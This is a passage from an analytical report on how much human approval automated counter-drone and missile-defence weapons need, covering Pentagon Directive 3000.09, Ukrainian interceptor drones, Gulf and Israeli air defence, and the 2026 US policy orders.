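Users have sometimes misunderstood what the rules allow. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, replied that Pelini was "simply wrong". Allen points out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that no Pentagon policy contained such a requirement, and that the department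 had exempted the kind of automation Pelini was discussing from its special senior review.

Pelini's mistake is still informative, because officials who believe they need human approval will buy equipment with an approval button. Some of the human control in these systems may come from habit or caution, and neither the law nor the technology would stop a later commander from removing it.

In a remark from that spring quoted by Allen, General Murray said that a human has to take part in a decision that has "a lethal effect against another human". That rule is stricter than Pentagon policy, as Allen notes, but it would let a machine shoot at a drone without a human taking part, so it is consistent with Murray's doubts about having a human approve every shot against a swarm.

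By 2026 the Pentagon's public position had moved towards automation, at least for base defence lasers like the one Emil Michael described in March. Manufacturers' descriptions are harder to rely on. Just Security warns that contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. A company may call a weapon "autonomous" to sell it to an army worried about swarms, and describe the same weapon as "operator on the loop" to reassure a parliament. Anduril's Altius attack drone shows that a weapon's label can differ from how it is used. To know what a counter-drone weapon will do, a buyer needs to see its settings and its crew's orders. Those orders may soon change in the United States, because the White House has told the Pentagon in a memorandum to review its directive on autonomous weapons.

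### Why these systems are acceptable

Groups that campaign for strict limits on autonomous weapons have been fairly relaxed about the older systems, and their view is better evidence than a manufacturer's reassurance. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, says that Phalanx and Goalkeeper, a similar Dutch gun, have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* describes the older systems as mostly defensive, often kept in one place with their operator nearby, and able to fire only at fixed types of target.

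The engineering suggests five conditions, and the last column of the table applies them to a base that faces small drones and has its own aircraft and drones.

| Condition | Phalanx at sea | Trophy | Rocket and mortar defence | Small drones near a busy base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast target with a distinctive signature | Mostly; a jet can resemble a missile | Yes | Yes | No |
| An object with nobody in it | Yes, if it is a missile | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is a drone |
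| Small, cleared area | Only if ships and aircraft keep away | Only if people stand clear | Partly | Rarely |
| Short activation | Usually possible | While the vehicle is in danger | Not during a long campaign | Not if drones come every night |
| Crew at hand | Yes | Yes, in a crewed vehicle | Yes | Usually |

The existing systems don't meet all five conditions either. Trophy's crew is at hand but can't stop it from firing, and a town under rocket fire may need its defence on for months. Both systems can still run unsupervised for longer because the threats they respond to are distinctive. Almost nothing except a weapon flies at a tank at 300 metres per second or follows a rocket's arc towards a town, so there is little else the system might mistake for a threat. Where the threat is less distinctive, as when Phalanx has to tell missiles from friendly jets, the crew has to rely more on the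 other conditions.

Small drones have a weak signature, and one flying at 30 metres per second would also fail Phalanx's speed test if the crew had set the minimum for missiles. Lowering the minimum to include it would also admit helicopters, light aircraft, some airliners coming in to land and the base's own drones. A minimum low enough for a slow quadcopter would admit geese as well.

The tests for course work no better at an airbase. Few harmless aircraft have reason to fly straight towards a warship at sea, but every friendly aircraft and drone flies straight towards its airbase when it returns. Iron Dome can predict where a rocket will land from the early part of its flight, but a computer cannot reliably do this for a drone, which can circle, turn back or dive at the last moment. An airbase's defences therefore mostly cannot use Iron Dome's rule for saving interceptors and filtering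 out harmless objects.

Drones still meet the condition that the target has nobody aboard, and this is the main reason to want automatic fire against them. A mistaken shot at a friendly drone costs money, and an army might willingly lose a few to protect a barracks. But the target must actually be unoccupied, so a system that can't tell a large drone from a light aircraft doesn't meet the condition.

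As with Patriot, enabling automatic fire only for short periods would limit mistakes here, because most friendly aircraft fly when no attack is under way. If drones come every night, though, the commander will have to enable it far more often.

A base can restore some of these conditions. It can ban friendly drones from one side of the perimeter at night and allow automatic fire only there. It can send returning aircraft through a narrow corridor, though an attacker who discovers the corridor will use it too. It can also delay its own flights during an attack. These measures bring conditions over the base closer to those around a ship at sea, but they limit the base's use of its own aircraft, and a civilian airport could hardly accept such limits for long.

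### Learned image recognition

A camera might distinguish between targets that radar cannot tell apart. A helicopter and a quadcopter may fly at the same speed on the same course, but they look different. The cameras on newer Phalanx guns already let a person check a target by eye. Object-recognition software could do the same for many targets at once.

This software lacks the kind of written rules that let investigators trace Patriot's mistake about the Tornado. Engineers train an image recognition model on thousands of labelled pictures, and it may do badly on pictures unlike those. ARI's example is a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would be less reliable over Russia or Germany. A counter-drone model trained on quadcopters in clear weather could likewise fail on a winged drone in fog, while still reporting high confidence.

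The older software made mistakes even though engineers could read its rules. Patriot's criteria matched a Tornado aircraft, and Phalanx's matched a cloud of chaff. But with readable rules, people can tell what a system will not fire at. If Phalanx fires only at objects above a certain speed, a captain can send helicopters past more slowly and know that it will not fire at them. No one can give a helicopter pilot a similar instruction for a learned model, because nobody can list in advance all the images that the model will label as a hostile drone.

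The remaining option is testing. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without an error to show with reasonable confidence that a model makes fewer than one error in 1,000 friendly passes, and about 120,000 to show fewer than one in 40,000, the limit that the 2003 figures implied for Patriot. Conditions in all of those trials would have to resemble those over the buyer's base.

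The enemy can also make the results out of date by changing the shape of its drones. Engineers then have to retrain the model, and the retrained model may make new mistakes. In CSIS's article, Allen raised the review of such updates as an unsettled question for Pentagon policy, because a full review after every update could make it impossible to keep a system current. He suggested that reviewers approve the process for retraining and testing, and specify which new features would need another review. A readable speed limit needs much less retesting and review, though a new kind of drone may make it useless.

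Designers can combine the two by having the system fire only when an object passes a fixed rule for place, course and speed and the camera software also recognises it as a hostile drone. The software can then only reduce the set of objects that the rule allows the weapon to shoot. If it mistook the friendly aircraft for a hostile drone, the aircraft would be in no more danger than under the rule alone, and the captain's instruction to the helicopter pilot would still work. The system will also hold fire on hostile drones that the software fails to recognise. If the software recognises nine out of ten, an attack by 20 drones will leave about two for someone to deal with by hand.

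## Recent wars: what mass drone attacks have demanded of defenders

On 13 and 14 May 2026 Russia launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles at Ukraine. The attack killed 24 people in Kyiv and was Russia's largest drone attack of the war up to mid-November, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia*. Ukrainian crews have faced large attacks like this for months, so their experience should show whether human decisions are too slow for a saturation attack.

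Most of the long-range attack drones are Shaheds, small Iranian-designed aircraft that usually carry a warhead to a place chosen before launch. Russia now builds its own versions, which it calls Gerans. Defence24's *Race for the skies* counts about 2,800 launched in 2023 and more than 41,500 in the first seven months of 2026, or nearly 200 a day. Jet-powered versions became common in August.

### An hour for the country, seconds for a gun crew

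A propeller-driven Shahed flies at about 250 km/h and a jet-powered one at about 600 km/h, according to *Jet-powered Shahed is not just weapon of destruction*, a Censor.NET summary of an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Texty. The propeller model needs about an hour to reach a city 250 km inside the border, and the jet model needs about 25 minutes. Either is plenty of time for someone to decide that the object is hostile and that crews may fire at it.

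Ukraine's mobile teams, which shoot at drones with machine guns, used to have about 60 seconds to respond to a Shahed but have only about six against a jet-powered one, according to The Times, as cited in UNN's *Russian jet-powered UAVs are making Ukraine’s mobile air defense teams ineffective*. This may be a weaker argument for automatic fire than it seems. Kyrylo Sazonov, a Ukrainian soldier, told 24 Канал, in *Чому реактивні дрони не збивають на кордоні*, that crews spend those seconds spotting the drone, aiming and shooting. He did not mention anyone waiting for approval.

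The geometry suggests why the time fell tenfold when the speed rose less than threefold. If a gun can reach a distance *r* and a drone passes directly overhead at height *h* and speed *v*, then

time within reach = 2√(r² − h²)/v

The table assumes a reach of 2 km.

| Drone | Height | Time within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller, 250 km/h | 500 m | 56 s |
| Jet, 600 km/h | 500 m | 23 s |
| Jet, 600 km/h | 1,900 m | 7 s |
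| Jet, 600 km/h | above 2,000 m | none |

The jet drones' height takes more time away from the crew than their speed does. They can fly as high as 10 km, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia surprises Ukraine with jet drones*. At that height they are out of a machine gun's reach, whoever authorises the shot.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses* describes a gun crew near Kyiv. Its commander, Volodymyr Serdiuk, watches the national radar picture on a tablet. A red marker crosses the map, someone shouts, and the drone flies past, out of range of the guns. The crew knew what it was before they saw it. Automation would help with the aiming, because a gun that aimed itself could use six seconds better than they can. Ukraine has put gun turrets around Kyiv, but covering the whole country with them would take a great deal of time and money.

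Russia also flies some drones very low. An interceptor company commander who uses the name Varshava told Ukrainska Pravda, in *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026), that Shaheds now sometimes come in at 100 metres, where trees and hills hide them from radar until they are almost overhead. Microphones can detect some of the drones that radar misses, but *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past* (Vivdych, 2026) reports a warning from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, that jet drones may get past some microphones too. A crew can therefore have little warning of a drone that has already spent an hour over Ukraine.

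Russia has the same trouble with Ukrainian drones. Its Defence Ministry said it shot down 1,336 of them in the early hours of 16 November. Business Standard's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says these drones cruise at about 150 km/h and that one attack hit a refinery in Omsk, about 2,500 km from the border. If the drones flew all the way at that speed, Russia had nearly 17 hours to decide whether to shoot. Radar struggles to spot the drones because they fly so low, and Thomas Withington of the British defence institute RUSI also blames Russia's size and air defences designed for other targets.

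### How a crew flies an interceptor drone

No country makes enough anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down hundreds of drones a day. Ukraine has therefore turned to interceptor drones, small aircraft that chase an attacking drone and ram it or explode beside it. Ukrainska Pravda gives their usual price as $1,140 to $2,275 each. Defence24 credits them with destroying more than 33,000 drones in March 2026. Russia was launching only about 6,000 long-range drones a month, so if the figure is right, most of those destroyed must have been reconnaissance and other smaller drones.

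Ukrainska Pravda describes an interceptor crew of three or four. A technician prepares the interceptor, an engineer fits the warhead, a pilot flies it and a navigator guides the pilot towards the target. Radar tracks both the interceptor and the attacker, and a regional centre decides which crew should take which attacker. Against Shaheds the crews mostly use multicopters, which reach 350 or even 400 km/h. They can launch one within a minute of putting it on the pad. Near the target the pilot aims through a camera, preferably at the warhead in the nose, because a Shahed that is knocked off course can still explode on the ground.

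Confirming the result can take longer than any of this. Euromaidan Press describes a pilot in an underground bunker who detonated his interceptor beside a Russian reconnaissance drone, then waited minutes for radar to confirm that the target was down.

A delay in approving the launch gives the attacker a longer lead. If the interceptor flies at speed *u*, chases from behind a drone flying at *v*, and launches *d* seconds late, then

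extra chase time = d × v/(u − v)

When an interceptor flying at 350 km/h chases a Shahed flying at 250 km/h, a ten-second delay adds 25 seconds to the chase. *Interceptor Training and Employment*, by two American soldiers, Bower and Martire (2026), describes a training course where students usually kept their interceptors in the air for ten to 15 minutes, so most crews could fly the extra 25 seconds.

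The formula has no solution for a jet drone because the interceptor is slower than its target, so the interceptor has to get in front and wait. A jet drone detected by radar 30 km away will arrive in three minutes, and the launch may take one of those minutes. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences* warns that jet drones may pass before an interceptor has climbed to their height. Saving ten seconds on approval would help, but a faster interceptor or a launch site farther forward would help much more.

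### What "95 per cent automated" leaves to a person

In June 2026 Ukraine announced a system that it said automates "95%" of an interception. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Next-generation interceptors*, says the system has worked in combat in the Kharkiv region. The operator watches the tracks, selects a target and orders the attack. The interceptor then flies to the target, recognises it and destroys it on its own. A person still approves each target, but nearly everything after that is automated. It is unclear what the 95% measures, and the decision to attack may be the hardest part of an interception even if it is only 5% of the steps.

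This kind of automation has mainly removed the pilot's work, which took far longer than the decision to attack. A person still makes that decision, although Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* says the automation removes the delay from human reaction time. If a crew spends ten minutes flying each interceptor by hand, it can attack six drones in an hour. An operator who needs ten seconds for each approval could order 360 attacks in the same time, given enough interceptors. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* similarly says that automatic guidance lets each operator deal with many more targets while still authorising every attack.

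Another Ukrainian interceptor, Octopus, may be more automated. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says that it can detect and destroy drones without a person approving each interception, which would be supervised automatic fire. The article gives no results, so it does not show that dropping the approval stopped more drones. Defence24 states more definitely that the operator of the newer system keeps the final authorisation.

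Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former Ukrainian prime minister who advises an interceptor brigade, expects that walls of interceptors will in future launch without a pilot as soon as radar detects a target (DroneXL, *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones*, 2026). Such a wall could still operate under a standing authorisation.

### What raised and lowered the share stopped

Ukraine's reported interception rate rose from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 90 per cent in March 2026 (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*), so the share getting through roughly halved. The rise came before the ministry announced its automated interceptor, and the ministry credited new air defence systems and improvements to existing ones.

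The jet drones undid some of that progress. UNN's *Zelenskyy stated that the interception rate of jet-powered "Shaheds" currently stands at 55%* reports that in late September President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine had shot down or suppressed just over 1,500 of the 2,730 jet drones launched that month, or 55 per cent, against more than 90 per cent of the ordinary Shaheds. Interceptor drones contributed little at first, and Defence24 estimates that they stopped only about a tenth of the jet drones in August.

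By mid-October the rate was 77 per cent, according to ISW figures in Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție*. Antena 3 credits better interceptor drones, which ISW found especially effective. UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* reports that F-16s, Mirages and MiG-29s were also key to stopping jet drones, according to the Ukrainian General Staff, and that Ukraine was adding gun systems and shoulder-fired missiles. These accounts do not suggest that people had stopped approving shots.

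Between 14 and 24 October the rate fell to about 74 per cent while restrictions disrupted Starshield, the American military satellite service that controls many of the fast interceptors. Fakti.bg describes the problem as a speed limit on Starlink terminals, which left the interceptors too slow to catch jets reliably. At September's pace of about 105 jet drones a day, a fall of three percentage points would let roughly 30 more through over ten days. Weather or a change in Russian tactics could also explain a fall that small.

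All these numbers come from governments at war. "Shot down or suppressed" includes drones that jamming sent off course, and some of those still hit something when they crash. Rates for a single raid can make the defence look better than it is over a longer period. Ukraine's air force claimed 84 per cent against jet drones on 30 September, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*, while the General Staff's three-month average was nearly 60 per cent. Russia's figures are less complete, because they leave out the number of drones that hit anything. Withington's rule of thumb is that about 10 per cent get through, which for the May attack would be around 157 drones.

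### Small drones at the front

Soldiers near the front face a different threat, the small explosive drone that a pilot a few kilometres away steers through its camera, often low and behind cover. At 100 km/h, a drone that comes round a building 100 metres away arrives in under four seconds. The Cipher Brief reports that, according to Ukrainian officials, drones accounted for more than 80 per cent of the enemy targets their forces destroyed by the end of 2025. It also reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week.

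Human speed is the limit when a drone is diving at someone. Nobody waits for authorisation then, but four seconds may be too little time for a person to see the drone, raise a gun and hit it. An automatic gun on a vehicle, with a range as short as Trophy's, might manage it, but it would have to distinguish the attacking drone from the defenders' own drones in the same sky. Bower and Martire, writing about interceptors, call identifying friendly forces a difficult challenge where several units' zones overlap. As with Trophy, soldiers standing nearby would also be at risk.

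### Iran's attacks on Israel and the Gulf

By the Israeli military's count, Iran sent about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles towards Israel on the night of 13 April 2024. Israel said that it and its allies stopped 99 per cent. The drones had to fly more than 1,000 km, which takes a Shahed at least four hours, so allied fighters had time to intercept many of them on the way. The ballistic missiles took about 12 minutes, which was little time to deal with so many targets, but Israel had expected an attack for days, so commanders could decide much of their response in advance. American officials later told reporters that about half of the ballistic missiles had failed by themselves, so the 99 per cent figure should be treated with caution.

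Limited interceptor stocks became a more visible problem in June 2025, when the United States helped to defend Israel through 12 days of Iranian attacks. According to press reports, US forces fired more than 100 THAAD interceptors, which destroy ballistic missiles at high altitude, and used up perhaps a quarter of the US supply. Automatic firing would have saved interceptors only if the software had also been better at holding fire against harmless missiles, as Iron Dome does with rockets that will land in fields.

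The war that the United States began against Iran in late February 2026 involved far more drones. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, said at the Council on Foreign Relations event *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* that Iran had used thousands of cheap drones with no detectable AI. In the first weeks, Iran fired them with ballistic and cruise missiles. It then concentrated the drones on American military sites and Gulf oil and gas plants, with some success, especially in Qatar.

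Distances in the Gulf are shorter than from Iran to Israel. A Shahed needs about 48 minutes to cross 200 km of water, but by the horizon formula, a coastal radar with its antenna at 20 metres could detect a drone flying at 100 metres from no more than 60 km away. That leaves at most 14 minutes, which is still ample for deciding about one drone. Amy McAuliffe, a former CIA official, said at the same event that Iran had also attacked radars and communications. If a base loses its radar, its defenders may not detect a drone until it is very close. At Tower 22 in Jordan, the defenders apparently had no decision to make because they did not detect the drone.

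Many friendly aircraft were also flying over the Gulf, and faster firing could have raised the risk of losses like those of the three American fighters over Kuwait.

### A swarm and a mass launch

Officials often call any large group of drones a swarm. Strictly, the drones in a swarm exchange information and respond to one another. If the defence destroys the drone that was heading for a radar, another takes over its target. In a mass launch, each drone follows its own instructions whatever happens to the rest. Planners can still time the drones to arrive together, so an attacker can saturate a defence without a swarm.

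Nearly all documented drone attacks of this kind have been mass launches rather than true swarms. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said at the Council on Foreign Relations event that he knew of no true AI-enabled swarm anywhere. In Ukraine he had seen one operator controlling five or perhaps ten drones, but he did not count that as a true swarm. McAuliffe said Iran had shown swarming technology at trade fairs since about 2021, but Feldstein said it was not in use in the Iran war.

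Ukrainska Pravda reports that some Shaheds and Gerberas, a cheaper type of drone, can relay radio signals to one another so that an operator in Russia can steer them. Varshava said that only a small proportion could do this and that most still flew pre-programmed missions. Relaying a person's commands does not require the drones to make decisions together. Some Shaheds have a rear-facing camera and swerve when it detects an interceptor, but each does that alone. DroneXL reports that Russia is testing small swarms in which Shaheds release smaller drones near the front, but the report does not show that the drones coordinate.

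*AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten autonomous drones as a swarm. The drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Their maker said that AI identified the targets within a selected area. Each drone could do that without communicating with the others, so the maker's account does not show that they operated as a swarm. They were also used for attack rather than defence.

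The distinction affects how long an approval stays valid. Most Shaheds fly predictable routes, so Ukrainian crews can plan ahead, and an operator who approves an interception 20 minutes away can expect the decision to still make sense when the interceptor arrives. Drones in a real swarm could split up, swap targets or change course together after the operator had matched each one to an interceptor. The matching would then have to be redone quickly, and software would do that better than a person. But the new decision would only be about which interceptor goes to which drone, since the drones would be just as hostile as before.

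### Whether the human check is already nominal

The Cipher Brief argues that Ukraine has kept people in the loop in name but has gradually lost the conditions that made their role meaningful. Its main evidence is Avengers, an AI platform that finds up to 12,000 enemy targets a week in video from drones and cameras. People still validate the targets, but the article suggests that tired analysts may approve whatever the software finds. It also argues that requiring human approval for every interception when defending against a saturation attack could lead to more deaths than supervised automatic fire.

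Twelve thousand a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night. A single analyst on duty would have to rush, but ten working at once would have more than eight minutes for each target. Whether the check is nominal therefore depends on staffing as well as the software's output, and the article does not give the number of analysts. Avengers also picks targets for Ukrainian attacks, where a mistake can kill civilians, so it is weak evidence about shooting down drones.

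By the same calculation, defenders spending ten seconds on each of the 1,567 drones in the May attack would need about four hours and 20 minutes in total. A handful of people could share that work over a night, so the workload is less alarming than the argument implies.

An operator who approves a shot with a quick click may still be checking almost nothing. A track from Russia, on a Shahed's usual route and at a Shahed's speed, gives the operator little reason to refuse. But few objects on such a track can be innocent, because Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights when the full-scale invasion began in 2022. An automatic system would benefit just as much from the absence of civilian flights, so Ukraine's experience supports automatic fire over a country that has grounded its airliners. Over the Gulf, such a minimal check would be much more dangerous, whether a person or a machine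 made it.

Bower and Martire argue the opposite, that defenders need trained crews and a working warning network before push-button interception. They took a Ukrainian interceptor course in which nearly half the class failed the entry flying test. On the usual video frequencies, only six to eight drones could operate in one area before seriously interfering with each other. They call push-button interception a noble goal but "currently economically and operationally divorced from reality", because it needs excellent radars, expensive cameras and AI models that can fail in bad weather. Ukraine's test near Kharkiv, which came after they wrote, shows that the technique can work, but not that Ukraine can afford it everywhere or that it works in fog.

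Before automation, Varshava also wanted enough crews to cover most of the approach routes and an interceptor that can fly in bad weather, even if it needs a pilot. One manufacturer told The Guardian that the biggest obstacle to faster interceptors was a lack of small jet engines, and that making enough interceptors to match the Russian attacks would take three or four months, according to Fakti.bg. Many of the F-16s that can catch jet drones were out of service awaiting repair when Hürriyet Daily News visited Serdiuk's crew.

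Ukraine is working to remove these current limits. Once interceptors are plentiful and fly themselves, human approval could become the bottleneck. If 200 drones reached one city within ten minutes and 200 automated interceptors were ready for them, four operators would be enough at ten seconds per approval. At one minute per approval, the city would need 20 operators, still far fewer than it would take to fly 200 interceptors by hand.

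## Rules: how states treat defence against sudden or massed attack

Under existing policy, an American base commander facing 200 drones could let automatic weapons fire at them. Since 2012, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, has included an exemption for supervised automatic fire against attacks too fast or too large for people to judge target by target. The Pentagon rewrote the directive in 2023, and the White House ordered another revision in June 2026.

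### The exemption in 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive covered "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". This wording matches the claims that people are too slow to stop time-critical attacks and too few to stop saturation attacks. In 2023 the department kept the phrase but widened what the weapons may defend.

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
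| Bases and other fixed sites | Sites with people on them | Sites with people on them, including by a networked weapon located elsewhere |
| Ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard | By a weapon on board | By a weapon on board or elsewhere on a network |
| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not covered | Covered once deployed on operations, with no mention of time-critical or saturation attacks |
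| Permitted targets | Anything except people | Materiel, meaning equipment |
| Supervision | A person must supervise | An operator must supervise |

The 2023 glossary does not define "time-critical" or "saturation", so it sets no threshold in seconds or targets for an attack to qualify. In the earlier example, where each approval takes ten seconds and operators have 85 seconds to respond, 20 drones would saturate one operator but not three. The same attack could therefore qualify at one base but not at another with more operators.

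Both versions of the exemption exclude people as targets, but neither requires the target to be unoccupied. An automatic gun that fires at soldiers climbing a fence is not exempt. The exemption does seem to cover a missile battery that fires at a crewed bomber, because a bomber is equipment. It would also seem to cover a rule for shooting down F-14s, and the crew of USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an F-14.

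The supervision requirement is also loose, because an operator need not be able to stop any particular shot. Under the 2023 definition, designers must enable operators to end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which limits only total damage. A Phalanx might fire 200 rounds before its operator reacts, and a tank's Trophy system finishes before the crew knows it has started. Either could still qualify if someone can switch it off before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the directive sets no figure for that level.

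Some weapons that fire at many targets do not need the exemption. The directive classes a weapon as "semi-autonomous", rather than autonomous, if it engages targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a model of aircraft. An operator who approves 40 tracks on a screen with one click would probably still be using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if they had examined none of them individually. If the commander instead sets the system to fire at any Shahed that appears, it becomes an autonomous weapon.

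### Weapons on a network and vehicles with nobody aboard

The 2012 exemption was written for weapons located at the place they defended, such as the Phalanx on a warship. The 2023 text allows a launcher to defend a base from several kilometres away, which helps against drones faster than the interceptor.

A networked weapon can also do more damage in the wrong place. The people supervising it may be unable to see what is near the launcher or under the interceptor's path. The exemption covers only "local" defence, but the directive sets no distance, and a longer-range weapon is more likely to hit something over another country's territory.

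The other addition covers weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The attack does not have to be sudden or massed, so an operator with ten minutes to decide could still leave the decision to the machine. The text gives no reason for this. A navy might reasonably want to protect an expensive drone ship whose supervisor is far away and has several others to watch. But the usual argument for automatic defence is that people will die if the weapon does not fire, and this does not apply to a ship with no one aboard. Its gun could also kill people by firing on a fishing boat wrongly identified as an attacker.

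The supervision requirement also applies to the drone ship. If the ship lost its radio link, nobody could end an engagement, so a gun that kept firing would be hard to describe as operator-supervised. Trophy's designers reportedly dealt with this by making the system shut down when an uncrewed vehicle loses contact.

### What the exemption does not remove

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The exemption removes only this special review. Emil Michael holds the research post, so he would help review an autonomous weapon that did not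 qualify for the exemption.

The rest of the directive still applies. The weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It must go through realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, its operators need training and clear procedures for switching it on and off, and lawyers must review it. Officials must also record why they think a weapon qualifies for the exemption. A commander who wants to use a base's anti-drone gun to hunt vehicles needs specific approval, because the exemption depends on the use as well as the hardware.

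The required human judgement can come before the moment of firing. A captain who sets speed limits, a safe sector and a time limit before switching on a Phalanx has exercised judgement over the use of force. Whether that judgement was "appropriate" depends on the circumstances, and the directive gives no formula for deciding it.

The directive therefore treats the three meanings of taking people "out of the decision" differently:

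- **No approval per target.** The exemption allows this for the defence of crewed ships and bases, as long as someone supervises.
- **No veto.** A weapon that nobody can stop does not count as operator-supervised, so it needs the senior review. The reviewers could still approve it.
- **No human decision at all.** A weapon that chose for itself when to start firing automatically, and at what, would be very hard to reconcile with the duty of human judgement.

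None of the three attacks in Michael's scenarios requires a weapon that the directive forbids. The exemption would cover a laser defending the sleeping base, if one operator stayed awake, and an automatic gun defending a warship against missiles. An orbital interceptor that protects a whole country is hard to call "local", so Golden Dome's weapons would probably need the senior review, though the deputy defence secretary can waive it in urgent cases.

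### The orders of 2026

The pressure to loosen these rules came from the wider push for military AI. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for adoption at "wartime speed". The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation interprets this as a judgement that moving slowly would be worse than fielding systems before the department has settled how to make them safe and oversee them. The strategy covers AI across the whole department rather than missile defence in particular.

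In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine is the official guide to how American forces decide what to fire at. A new chapter on the future predicts a move from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor. It also says the speed of warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

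This is closer to official support for the argument than anything in the directive, but "may require" is a forecast and gives no one permission to fire. The same document warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and says clear ethical guidelines are necessary, but doesn't supply them. It also covers targeting in general, so the short warning time of a missile attack can justify only a small part of what it describes.

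The Pentagon's reply to Bloomberg was more cautious than the doctrine. An official said that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. But Phalanx and Patriot can both select and strike targets by themselves in automatic mode. The official's statement could still be true if the department does not count their software as AI, but then it offers no reassurance about those weapons.

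On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and whether the department had considered that an enemy might deliberately provoke an accident so that an ally would expel American forces from its bases (Gallego, 2026).

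The evidence is stronger for the risk of friendly fire. Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen in two accidents in 2003, both caused partly by the computer misclassifying the aircraft. Deliberate provocation is more speculative, but the simulated coastal defence sent an interceptor after a forged drone, which shows how an enemy might attempt it.

Gallego also worried that the revision would shorten testing. The concern is reasonable for weapons that rely on learned image recognition, because a deadline can speed up the paperwork without reducing the number of trials needed. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 error-free trials, or a month at 100 friendly passes a day. Showing a rate below one in 40,000 takes 120,000 such trials, or more than three years.

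Congress has so far mostly required the defence department to keep it informed. The annual defence act for 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. Neither act sets a minimum level of human control.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a timetable dated 30 November for a new headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. The milestones Vincent lists include nominating a commander, creating careers in robotics and consulting Congress, but not new rules on autonomous weapons.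 The Pentagon may have revised the directive without announcing it, since the targeting doctrine came to light only about two months after its approval.

If the revision mainly speeds up or removes the senior review, it will do little for ship and base defence, which is already exempt. Orbital interceptors might benefit, as would weapons that search for targets on the ground. Advocates of the ground-search weapons need a justification other than having only 90 seconds to stop an incoming missile.

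### Delays in getting the weapon

Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum addresses a different delay. It is meant to reform the long approval processes for buying and fielding weapons that can bring down drones. He issued it in late September and a corrected version on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must now record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work.

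For many bases, delays in getting permission to install weapons are probably a more important problem than slow software. If a base waits three months for permission to install a gun, faster software cannot stop the drones that arrive in the meantime. Tower 22, the outpost in Jordan where a drone killed three soldiers in 2024, apparently had no weapon that could have shot it down, though its defenders also needed better sensors.

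The memorandum is a good example of how to reduce delay without removing people from decisions to fire. An official could approve a gun in a day, and its crew could still authorise every shot.

But the reporting rule also puts pressure on officials to approve jammers. An official who refuses one because an airport is nearby must report the danger of refusing, but as Vincent describes the memorandum, an official who approves one need not record the danger to aircraft. Many of the drones that worry the Pentagon have appeared over bases in the United States, where airliners and private aircraft share the sky. After the attack on USS Stark, American captains also received a clear message about the consequences of holding fire, and USS Vincennes shot down an airliner the following year.

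The corrected version of the memorandum dropped a line about coordinating a review before fielding with the help of a particular deputy general counsel. Completed legal reviews now go through the task force's own lawyer. Those reviews still have to happen, so the memorandum has not removed every check that takes time.

### A five-second minimum

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive this minimum when a mission required it, if they notified Congress. Time-critical defensive systems would be exempt.

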